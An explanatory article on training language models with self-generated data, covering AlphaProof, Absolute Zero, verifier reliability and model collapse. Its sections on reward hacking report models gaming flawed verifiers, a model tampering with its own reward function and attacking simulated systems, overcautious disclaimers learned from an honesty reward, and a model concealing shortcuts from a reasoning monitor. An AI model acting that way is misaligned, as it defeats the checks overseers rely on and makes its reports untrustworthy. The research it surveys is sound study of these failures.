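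Results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, suggest that AlphaProof's network learned a good deal and that the system was not just searching harder. The final network solved about 30% of these problems with only 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not do even with vastly more search. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. Another system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was enough for a silver medal.

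### Cutting a search down to a solution

A search may try thousands of steps, most of which don't lead to a solution. A Lean proof needs only the steps on the branches that succeed, so AlphaProof can drop the rest. It also loses a point for every step, which rewards short proofs. In board games the reduction is even greater. Anthony and colleagues could store the result of each 10,000-simulation search in under a kilobyte, as a list of how often the search had tried each move.

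A language model might do the same with the counting problem. Suppose its first answer is 524. It then tests its method on the numbers from 1 to 21, where the method gives 11 but counting one by one gives 12. It traces the error to subtracting 21 twice, returns to the original problem, adds back the 47 multiples of 21 and gets 571. The developers could cut all of this down to one line, 999 − 333 − 142 + 47 = 571, with a sentence explaining the last term. A successor trained on the short version may correct for the overlap from the start, and can then use its own search for something harder.

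The steps the developers cut may also be worth learning. The model caught its mistake by testing its method on a small case, and the short version leaves out that test. A developer who wants the successor to check its work might keep the test and cut only the aimless steps. Models also cannot learn every kind of search. Chen and colleagues cite a negative result on procedures that models can carry out step by step but cannot learn from written records of the steps.

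### Problems the model writes for itself

In Go, self-play automatically keeps the difficulty right because the opponent is always about as good as the player. Even a game between two beginners produces a winner. But with a fixed list of mathematics problems, an improving model comes to solve some every time and learns nothing more from them, while others remain too hard.

AlphaProof gives priority to those of its 80 million statements that it has rarely tried or solves only some of the time, and allows more search after each failure. For the hardest problems, another model produces hundreds of thousands of variations on a single problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original. This raised the share of past Olympiad problems solved from 44% to 58%, but used about 1,000 times as much compute. The gain was about five percentage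 points for each tenfold increase in compute, slightly more than the four from longer searches alone.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write all of its own practice problems. One language model plays two roles, a proposer that writes programming puzzles and a solver that attempts them. Every puzzle involves a short program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

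- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that works.
- Given a description and some examples of inputs and outputs, it writes the program.

The proposer writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output, so the proposer does not need to supply the answer. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different results when run twice. It runs code again to check the solver's answer, so neither the proposer nor the solver grades its own work.

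The proposer's reward keeps the puzzles near the limit of the solver's ability. The solver tries each puzzle several times. The reward is 0 if every try succeeds or every try fails, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. A puzzle solved in one of eight tries therefore earns 0.875, and a puzzle solved in seven of eight earns 0.125.

A puzzle that is too hard will probably go unsolved in all eight tries and earn the proposer nothing. If the true success rate is p and the solver makes n tries, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n. This is highest when p is about 26% with eight tries and about 6% with 64, so more tries favor harder puzzles. As the solver improves, its success rate on old puzzles rises above the best level, and the proposer earns more by writing harder ones.

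Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single trivial program that returns whatever input it receives. Training raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. The model's overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Larger models gained more, with overall averages rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

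The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from a lot of human text and code. The gains also depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1, a model from another family, gained 3.2 points from its own puzzles and 4.5 from a method that used human-made problems.

Several projects have since extended the approach. In R-Zero, a challenger and a solver develop together from one base model, and Agent0 does something similar for tasks that require tools. Of the successors covered in the July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, self-play in formal theorem proving has the strongest verification. One role proposes statements, the other tries to prove them, and a proof checker examines every step. *Absolute Zero*'s puzzles must be programs that a computer can run in full, whereas a theorem can cover infinitely many cases and the checker will still reject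 an invalid proof. But the checker doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. Chen and colleagues also warn that proposers tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn the reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn.

### How far the comparison with Go holds

People who expect large gains from model-generated training data often cite AlphaGo Zero, and sceptics reply that Go is a special case. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, claims learning and reasoning beyond the human level only in "the narrow domain of combinatorial board games".

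Some of the features that make Go suit a neural network turned out not to matter. Silver and colleagues list several: the rules are the same all over the board, the board can be rotated or reflected, a move only places a stone on a point, and games don't end in draws. Chess has none of them, and AlphaZero still mastered it.

Three features the games share seem more important. Their rules are exact, so a program can look ahead without guessing what position a move will lead to. A program can also play millions of games without human opponents or physical equipment, though it does need compute. Finally, the score is a perfect measure of success, because winning is the whole aim of the game. Most work people do with language has none of these features. A model cannot play out a patient's reaction to a treatment thousands of times, and no rule decides which of two history essays is better.

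The best reply to the sceptics is that people can build these features outside board games. Lean has exact rules, needs little compute to simulate each step, and reliably checks every proof. Mathematics has no single starting position, so 80 million problems translated into Lean served instead. Computers can also run code exactly and with little compute, though tests may miss errors. The comparison with board games therefore works well for mathematics and much of programming.

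For other work, the forum post *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* argues that perfect scoring may be unnecessary. Judging is often easier than producing, and the post says language models should become good judges of results they could not yet achieve themselves, such as a poem or a repair to a large program. This was a prediction rather than an experimental result, but arithmetic partly supports the argument. If a model is right a quarter of the time, a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones leaves a set that is three-quarters right. But on a problem the model solves once in 10,000 tries, the same judge would pass more than 1,000 wrong answers for every right one.

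## How the data are checked and what errors get through

A verifier can reject a correct answer, so that the developers lose a training example they paid to generate, or accept a wrong one (a false positive), so that the successor learns the mistake. False positives are usually worse when each model generates training data for the next, because the successor may repeat the mistake in the next round and the same verifier may accept it again.

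### Kinds of verifier

The table lists seven kinds of verifier, starting with those least likely to accept wrong work.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The statement may not match the intended problem |
| Known answer | The final answer matches the key | The reasoning, or the key |
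| Software tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on any other input |
| Human expert | A knowledgeable person found no fault | Anything the expert missed |
| Model judge with written criteria | Another model scored the output as meeting the criteria | Work that only looks right, or qualities the criteria omit |
| Trained reward model | The output resembles work that people rated highly | Work that shares only the surface of good work |
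| Majority vote | The model gives this answer more often than any other | Any mistake the model makes habitually |

This ranking of checks by reliability is rough, especially in the middle, because a careful expert is more reliable than most software tests but a hurried one is not. Chen and colleagues use a similar ranking, with proof checkers at the top and a model's agreement with itself at the bottom. They find that training loops improve most when they use checks near the top, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

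A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose someone translates the earlier counting problem into Lean and writes "up to 1,000" instead of "below 1,000". The count becomes 572, because 1,000 is divisible by neither 3 nor 7, and Lean will accept a valid proof of 572 although the original answer is 571. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, found statements with missing conditions and others with contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows. Some statements were wrong because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

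AlphaProof could still practise on mistranslated problems, but mistranslations matter more when developers use a proof to check an answer to the original problem. JURY-RL is a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a precision of 84.5% for the system, which means about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

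Checking a model's final answer against an answer key rarely lets a wrong answer through. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that simple matching programs accept are correct. The same programs reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of format, as when the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". On general science questions, they reject about half of the correct answers. They can also have bugs; one program accepted any answer that was off by one if the correct answer was at least 10,000.

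Software tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. Suppose a program must count the numbers below n divisible by neither 3 nor 7. A program that subtracts the multiples of 21 twice is right for every n up to 21, so tests at 10 and 20 would not catch the error. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a repair known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Having a model write more tests didn't solve this, since 61.9% of the tests it wrote were defective and rejected the correct repair.

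Model judges can assess work that has no answer key or test, but they make more mistakes. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a matching program accepted none. A judge can also apply written criteria correctly and still reward poor work if the criteria leave out something important. People write most of the criteria, keys and tests, and they make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

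A majority vote needs no outside help, because the model answers a question many times and the most common answer serves as the key. In the counting problem, five of the eight solutions gave 524, so the vote would reward the mistake and penalise the two correct solutions. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues that the same survey describes, the majority was right on only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong majority answer and so rightly received no reward.

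### Why harder problems need a stricter verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 300 correct answers and 700 wrong ones. The verifier keeps the 300 correct answers and 35 wrong ones, so about 90% of the kept data are correct. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the verifier keeps 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the kept data are correct.

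| Model's success rate | Correct share of kept data | False-positive rate needed for 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 69% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.011% |

If a verifier accepts a fixed share of wrong answers, errors make up more of the training data as problems get harder. This is a problem for a data loop, which has to move on to harder problems once the model has mastered the easy ones. Each time the model's success rate falls by a factor of ten, the verifier has to accept wrong answers about a tenth as often to keep the data equally clean.

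In practice the error rate may not stay fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which a model judging answers without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a strong one. The judge also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

Still, data that are 17% correct can improve a model that was right 1% of the time. Later gains depend on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. Suppose the successor imitates the kept answers exactly, so it is right 17% of the time. If the verifier errs at random, it again accepts 5% of the wrong answers, and the correct share rises to 80% in the second round and 99% in the third. But if it always accepts the same wrong answers, it will reject nothing the successor produces, and accuracy will stay at 17% in every later round.

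Reinforcement learning shows a similar difference. With random errors, the average gap in reward between right and wrong attempts shrinks from 1 to J = 1 − a − b, where a is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and b is the share of correct ones it rejects. As long as J is positive, training should still push towards correct answers, but more slowly. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, so J was 0.2, and one model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. But a positive J doesn't guarantee improvement. Gupta and Joshi point out that another model, Llama 3.1, collapsed in the same study when only 30% were flipped.

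### How training exploits a flawed verifier

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training makes every rewarded output more likely, including those the verifier accepted by mistake.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied an early form of this in 2022, using reward models. Chen and colleagues summarise the finding as a curve in which true quality rises to a peak and then falls as training optimises the reward model's score harder. At first, the easiest way to score higher is to produce better work. Later, the easiest gains may come from features that the reward model scores too highly, such as length or a confident tone.

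More recent experiments show that the damage from a flawed verifier depends on the flaw. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed verifiers, as Gupta and Joshi describe. When the word "python" triggered a false positive, accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the trigger was an answer opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because it gave too little advantage over answering properly. A flaw can also stay harmless if the model never produces the trigger by chance, because training then has nothing to reinforce.

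Flaws that nobody planted can have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to approve phrases that typically introduce reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

Models can exploit a verifier without using a strange phrase, even when the verifier works as designed. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find a logical rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right labels, so models could get full marks by listing each example's label without finding a rule. Training with this verifier produced the shortcut. The shortcut disappeared when the researchers used a stricter verifier that also required the answer to work on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a list of the original labels is useless.

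Researchers usually don't know the true quality of every attempt during training, so they infer hacking from later tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this by turning written policies into programs that can score each output exactly. The researchers made seven degraded versions of the verifier and trained a model with 4 billion weights against each, while the exact version scored every output in the background. Training against one over-lenient verifier led to lower true performance than training on exact rewards in every repeat of the experiment, and most of the drops were statistically significant. A second lenient verifier with a different design did even more harm.

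The number of errors a verifier lets through is a poor guide to the damage they do. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate never changed. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 shared one, it ended at 16% on average, though single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by 60 percentage points on average.

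Training on one problem affects the model's answers to the others because they all share the same weights. Each time the verifier accepts a mistake on one problem, the model becomes more likely to make it on every problem, and each time the verifier rejects it, the model becomes less likely to. Training mostly removes a mistake that the verifier accepts on one problem in 64, but nothing counteracts a mistake that it accepts on all of them. Li and colleagues found that two repairs to the verifier could fix the same number of its errors but result in true accuracies up to 38 points apart. The flaws were artificial and the model had only about 100,000 weights, so the numbers won't carry over to large models, but developers could use the same idea to decide which errors to fix first.

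Developers can't detect these errors by watching the reward rise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong, so developers need some outside information about correctness. In the paper's experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

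### Flawed checks at Anthropic and Google

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning (RL) on its Mythos Preview model after finding signs of reward hacking, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A reward meant to encourage honesty had taught the model to add too many disclaimers. The company was also producing RL environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

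Human reviewers also let errors through. Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, which left flawed environments in training for longer. To see how much this could matter, the company trained a model on 80 environments with known exploitable flaws. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its own reward function and attacked simulated computer systems to complete its tasks. The mixture was deliberately bad, but the result suggests that training with a flawed verifier can cause broader misbehavior, not only wrong answers to particular problems. In a later post, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

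Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

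In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the check, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Developers therefore cannot safely penalise suspicious reasoning and then rely on the same reasoning to filter the next round's data. A filter that looked only for openly mentioned shortcuts would have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start of the penalised run and more than one in three at the end.

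Shortcuts can also pass from one model to the next. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without those examples also learned to hack, but their performance only levelled off. The experiment included too few models to show how much the examples raised the risk.

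### Can verifiers improve along with the models?

The calculation with a 5% false-positive rate assumes that the verifier stays the same while the problems get harder. If better models also make better verifiers, the data might stay mostly correct. When only 1% of attempted solutions are correct, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the correct share of the data from 17% to 91%.

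Some evidence suggests that larger or more accurate verifiers produce better models. In a coding experiment by Plesner and colleagues, the best score was 0.871 when the model was trained against a verifier with 30 billion weights, compared with 0.704 for one with 4 billion. Yan and colleagues found that judges with at least 92% accuracy improved a model, while those at or below 81% made it worse than before training. Developers can also train a judge on its own known weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that when one team did this, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses caused by false positives disappeared.

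But a fresh search found new phrases that still fooled the repaired judges about 9% to 31% of the time. Higher accuracy on a fixed test doesn't always help training much either. xVerify, a trained checker that classifies answers far more accurately than a standard matching program, improved the resulting model by only 0.8 points. And when Liu and colleagues used judges that reason before scoring, the hacking became harder to detect, because the trained models learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality.

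The reply fails most clearly when the generator and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge catches almost every error in other models' work but, like the generator, fails to add back the multiples of 21. It will accept all five solutions that give 524. Even if it also accepts the two correct solutions and rejects the one with the arithmetic error, only two of the seven solutions it keeps are correct. The judge's average accuracy on other errors doesn't help, because it misses the error that this generator makes.

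Training the judge on its own verdicts would then strengthen the mistake. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop and cite evidence that rewards based on a model's confidence reinforce the errors it is most sure about. Another method they discuss, Self-Trained Verification, trains the verifier as well as the generator, but they consider it an open question whether this removes the circularity or only moves it. Majority voting is an extreme case, since the model supplies both the answers and the verdict. In one long training run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

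Adding more judges helps only if they fail on different answers. Two independent judges that each accept 5% of wrong answers would both accept only one wrong answer in 400. If only 1% of the generated answers are correct, requiring both judges to accept an answer would raise the correct share of the data from 17% to 80%. Nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. But when Kohli compared nine leading models as judges, their errors overlapped so much that they were worth only about two independent votes.

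Judges from outside the loop can do better, even when no program can certify the whole result. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service model for a food-delivery company over five rounds. A stronger outside model inspected its conversations and helped construct corrections, a simulator checked whether actions such as refunds had happened, and a person approved each release. The share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Some of that drop could come from the model learning what the inspector looks for, since accuracy in the simulator rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. But customer satisfaction also improved, from 4.6 points below that of the commercial model being replaced to 1.7 points above. Learning the inspector's preferences would not explain that improvement by itself.

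The outside check doesn't have to be perfect or cover every problem. JURY-RL combines a majority vote with a Lean proof of the winning answer. Its precision was 84.5%, yet in one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, models trained this way did about as well as models trained with real answer keys, averaging 35.40 across nine tests compared with 35.56. In a study by Wang and colleagues, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

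## Why training on unchecked output makes models worse

Even a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers keeps the other 95% out of the training data. If nobody checks, all the mistakes in a model's output reach its successor. The successor also never sees anything its predecessor could have written but happened not to. Over many rounds, these errors and omissions can build up into model collapse. This is a serious objection to the data loop because the loss of variety is mathematically certain when samples are finite and no outside data is added.

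### A bell curve that narrows

In the simplest case, the model is a bell curve fitted to 100 people's heights and described by its centre and its variance (the average squared distance from the centre). Each later model is a bell curve fitted only to 100 new heights drawn from the previous curve.

The 100 heights lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the fitted variance is 1% too small on average. The next round starts from the narrower curve and loses another 1%. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

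The loss is greatest among extreme heights. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the average stays the same, the share of heights within one original standard deviation of the average rises from 68% to 90%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. Checking only the average height would not reveal this change.

The 37% average overstates how much variance a typical run keeps, because a few lucky runs pull it up. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance is left. Statisticians can correct the fit by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at its original level in every round. But the typical run's variance still falls to about 36% of its original level after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average from falling. *A Probabilistic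 Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging collapse by single runs, since a developer trains only one line of models.

Rare cases also vanish first when the outputs are distinct options, such as different methods for solving a problem. One less obvious method for the counting problem from earlier sections uses the fact that every block of 21 consecutive numbers contains 12 that are divisible by neither 3 nor 7. If a model uses this method in 1% of its solutions, a sample of 100 solutions has a 37% chance of not including it. If the sample doesn't include it, a successor that copies the sample's frequencies exactly will never use the method, so it can't reappear in later samples. A method used in 10% of solutions has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of vanishing in the same round.

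Under exact copying, this continues until one solution is left, and each solution's chance of being that one equals its starting share. In the original example, five of the eight solutions gave 524 and two gave the right answer, 571. If those are the model's true frequencies, unchecked copying has a 62.5% chance of producing a model that always answers 524 and a 25% chance of producing one that always answers 571. Averaged over many runs, accuracy stays at 25% throughout. Sampling error alone therefore removes variety without lowering average accuracy, so the decline in accuracy must come from other errors.

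### The language-model experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two errors that remain even when larger samples reduce sampling error. A network may be unable to represent the true pattern, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also favour certain wrong answers.

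The Nature paper made the objection famous. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then gave the model each passage of 64 tokens (word fragments) and had it predict the next 64, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection, used it to generate another, and so on.

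The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 20 is roughly equivalent to choosing each token from 20 equally likely options. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. That is clearly worse, though still far better than the 115 the model scored before training on any of that text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and for twice as many passes, performance declined only slightly.

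Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, so their output became less varied. They also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The models repeated themselves a lot, but repetition did not cause the decline, since penalising it made perplexity worse.

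The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the decline because it looks for the most probable continuation and so removes rare wording. In a later experiment that supports this explanation, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models got worse faster when they generated text by sticking closely to the most likely words.

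### Replacing old data or adding to them

Shumailov and colleagues discarded the old data after each round of their main experiment. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with keeping everything. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained a fresh model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Prediction error rose each time new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping a fixed reference, which did not need to be written by people.

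The researchers also proved a bound for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Each round adds noise. If the newest data replace the old, all of this noise reaches the next model, and after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only a fraction 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error falls between these two cases if each round discards the old data but generates a new set as large as the accumulated one would have been.

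| Rounds | Replace with same amount | Replace with growing amount | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. Accumulation limits the damage, but no later model in this setting is better than the first. When Gerstgrasser's team trained image generators on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and the later models no longer seemed to produce rare details such as glasses and other accessories.

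Whether such a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. In *Position* (2025), which shares two authors with Gerstgrasser's paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's team said collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising.

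Even Shumailov's results fit different definitions. Their theorem states that the fitted bell curve's variance vanishes and that its expected distance from the original grows without limit. The distance grows because the curve's centre shifts a little with every sample and nothing pulls it back. The lost tails don't cause this growth, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. With 100 samples per round and the corrected fit, the centre's expected squared displacement equals the original variance after 100 rounds. In the language-model experiment, by contrast, perplexity rose, fell back a little and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

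Schaeffer's team also estimates how long collapse would take. When sampling is the only source of error, the number of rounds before a single possibility remains grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing collapse. This is reassuring about total collapse, but rare cases disappear much earlier, and the estimate leaves out errors that more data cannot fix. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), several studies have found that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse. Schaeffer predicts that models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic text will not fail catastrophically, but will lose some of the rare material.

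Recent theory suggests that collapse depends more on where the training data originally came from than on whether a model wrote them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. A model collapses if its data trace back, through any number of other models, to one with no stable source of its own. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that generated the data learned only from stable sources. Repeated copying can even bring out structure. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, generations of simple networks that learn from generated data can settle on a well-organised dataset, though the theory does not yet cover the nonlinear networks used in practice.

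### Zenil's argument against unlimited self-improvement

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turned the collapse results into a general argument against an AI singularity. An early version of the paper called training on self-generated data "a pathway to self-destruction". The argument depends on α, the share of each round's training data that comes fresh from the world. A system that improves without people must come to rely on its own output, so the early version assumes that α shrinks towards zero. It also assumes that each model learns by matching the frequencies in a finite sample. Under these assumptions, the models lose variety and their picture of the world drifts, like the centre of the bell curve.

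The current version is more careful. It says that synthetic data are not "intrinsically destructive", corrects two of the earlier formulations and considers the cumulative amount of outside grounding. The loop can still correct its errors as α, the share of fresh data, shrinks to zero, if it shrinks slowly enough. Each round leaves a fraction 1 − α of any initial error in place, ignoring sampling error. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., about 1% of the error is left after 100 rounds, and the remainder approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., they add up to a finite total and half the error stays forever. The current version also shows that with no outside data and samples of size N, expected diversity is multiplied by exactly 1 − 1/N each round, as in the bell curve.

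Zenil's remedy is symbolic model synthesis, in which a system looks for programs, equations or causal models that could have produced the data. If a model has seen only 2, 4, 6 and 8, copying their frequencies gives back the same four numbers. The rule "add 2" also predicts 10, which an observation can confirm or refute. In the early version of the paper, Zenil presented such methods as a way to escape collapse. The current version stresses that a short rule can be wrong and needs an independent test, so symbolic methods are a way to use outside evidence rather than replace it.

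An experiment in the current version shows how much outside evidence matters. Hidden rules generated 48 sequences of binary digits. Three loops started with the first eight digits of each sequence and ran for 14 cycles. A loop that treated its own predictions as evidence predicted later digits with 53.8% accuracy, little better than chance. A loop that received one randomly chosen true digit per cycle reached 99.0%, and one that requested the digit for which its prediction was least certain reached 100%. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so the failing loop had no internal sign of its errors. The task was easier than most real ones because every hidden rule was on a list that the system could search.

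In another test, the system was given only 16 digits. Averaging the predictions of every listed rule that fitted those digits gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same digits. Giving shorter programs more weight lowered accuracy to 65.4%. The advantage therefore came from having a list of candidate rules to search, not from the preference for simple rules emphasised in Zenil's theory.

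### What selection and computation add

The early version also relied on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. If a successor's only source of information about the world is its predecessor's output, it can't contain more information about the world than its predecessor did.

Gwern's essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* replies that model output in actual use is rarely a plain sample. A person who picks the best of 1,024 outputs adds at most 10 bits of information, and a comment that points out a mistake can be even more valuable. An answer written with access to private documents reflects what they contain, and an old model may preserve material that its developer has since deleted. In all these cases the successor learns from something besides its predecessor, so the inequality no longer limits it to the information its predecessor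 contained.

Gwern adds that models often lack computation rather than information. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes enormous calculation. A network trained on games by Stockfish, the chess program, can learn to play well without searching. The games contain no information beyond what the rules imply, but they give the network the results of computation it would otherwise have to do itself. Similarly, the wording of the counting problem already determines the answer, 571.

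This is a good answer to the claim that self-generated data must be worthless. But Gwern goes too far in calling the collapse results "inapplicable to all real-world scenarios", because rare material can disappear even when developers keep the original data. Selection also adds information only about what the selector looks for. For example, picking the most charming of 1,024 answers adds up to 10 bits of information about charm, but it may add none about truth.

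### What the theorems prove about a loop with a verifier

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested selection among a model's outputs on a problem with exact answers. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that close for only 19.2%. The model's own ratings therefore often failed to pick out a good answer it had produced.

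They then trained new models on this kind of output. With 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times the original number, a new model did worse than the model that generated them. When a perfect verifier selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled.

Feng and colleagues also proved how good a verifier needs to be in an idealised case with two possible labels and unlimited data. Let φ be the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training succeeds completely if the generator's error rate is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ) and fails completely if it is above. In other words, correct labels must outnumber wrong ones in the kept data. If the verifier keeps every correct label and 5% of wrong ones, training succeeds even when the generator is wrong 95% of the time. When there are many possible answers, the wrong ones may disagree with each other, so the correct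 answer could win with a smaller share.

The more capable model was not always the better verifier. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, selection by the more capable Llama 3 worked about as well as choosing at random, but Llama 2's selection of its own summaries improved the next model. Feng's team attributes the improvement to the choice of articles, because Llama 2 could pick the ones it handled well from a larger pool than it had trained on.

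Feng's theorem covers one round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves results for many rounds, again for linear regression. Without a verifier, each round only adds noise to the model. With a verifier, each round also pulls the model part of the way towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges on that estimate, so it reaches the truth only if the verifier is unbiased.

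This explains how a model can improve for several rounds and then get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's estimate starts 10 units above the truth, the verifier's estimate is 2 units below it, and each round halves the distance between the two. The model's error goes from 10 to 4, 1, −0.5 and −1.25, and approaches −2. The model is most accurate after three rounds and gets worse with each later one.

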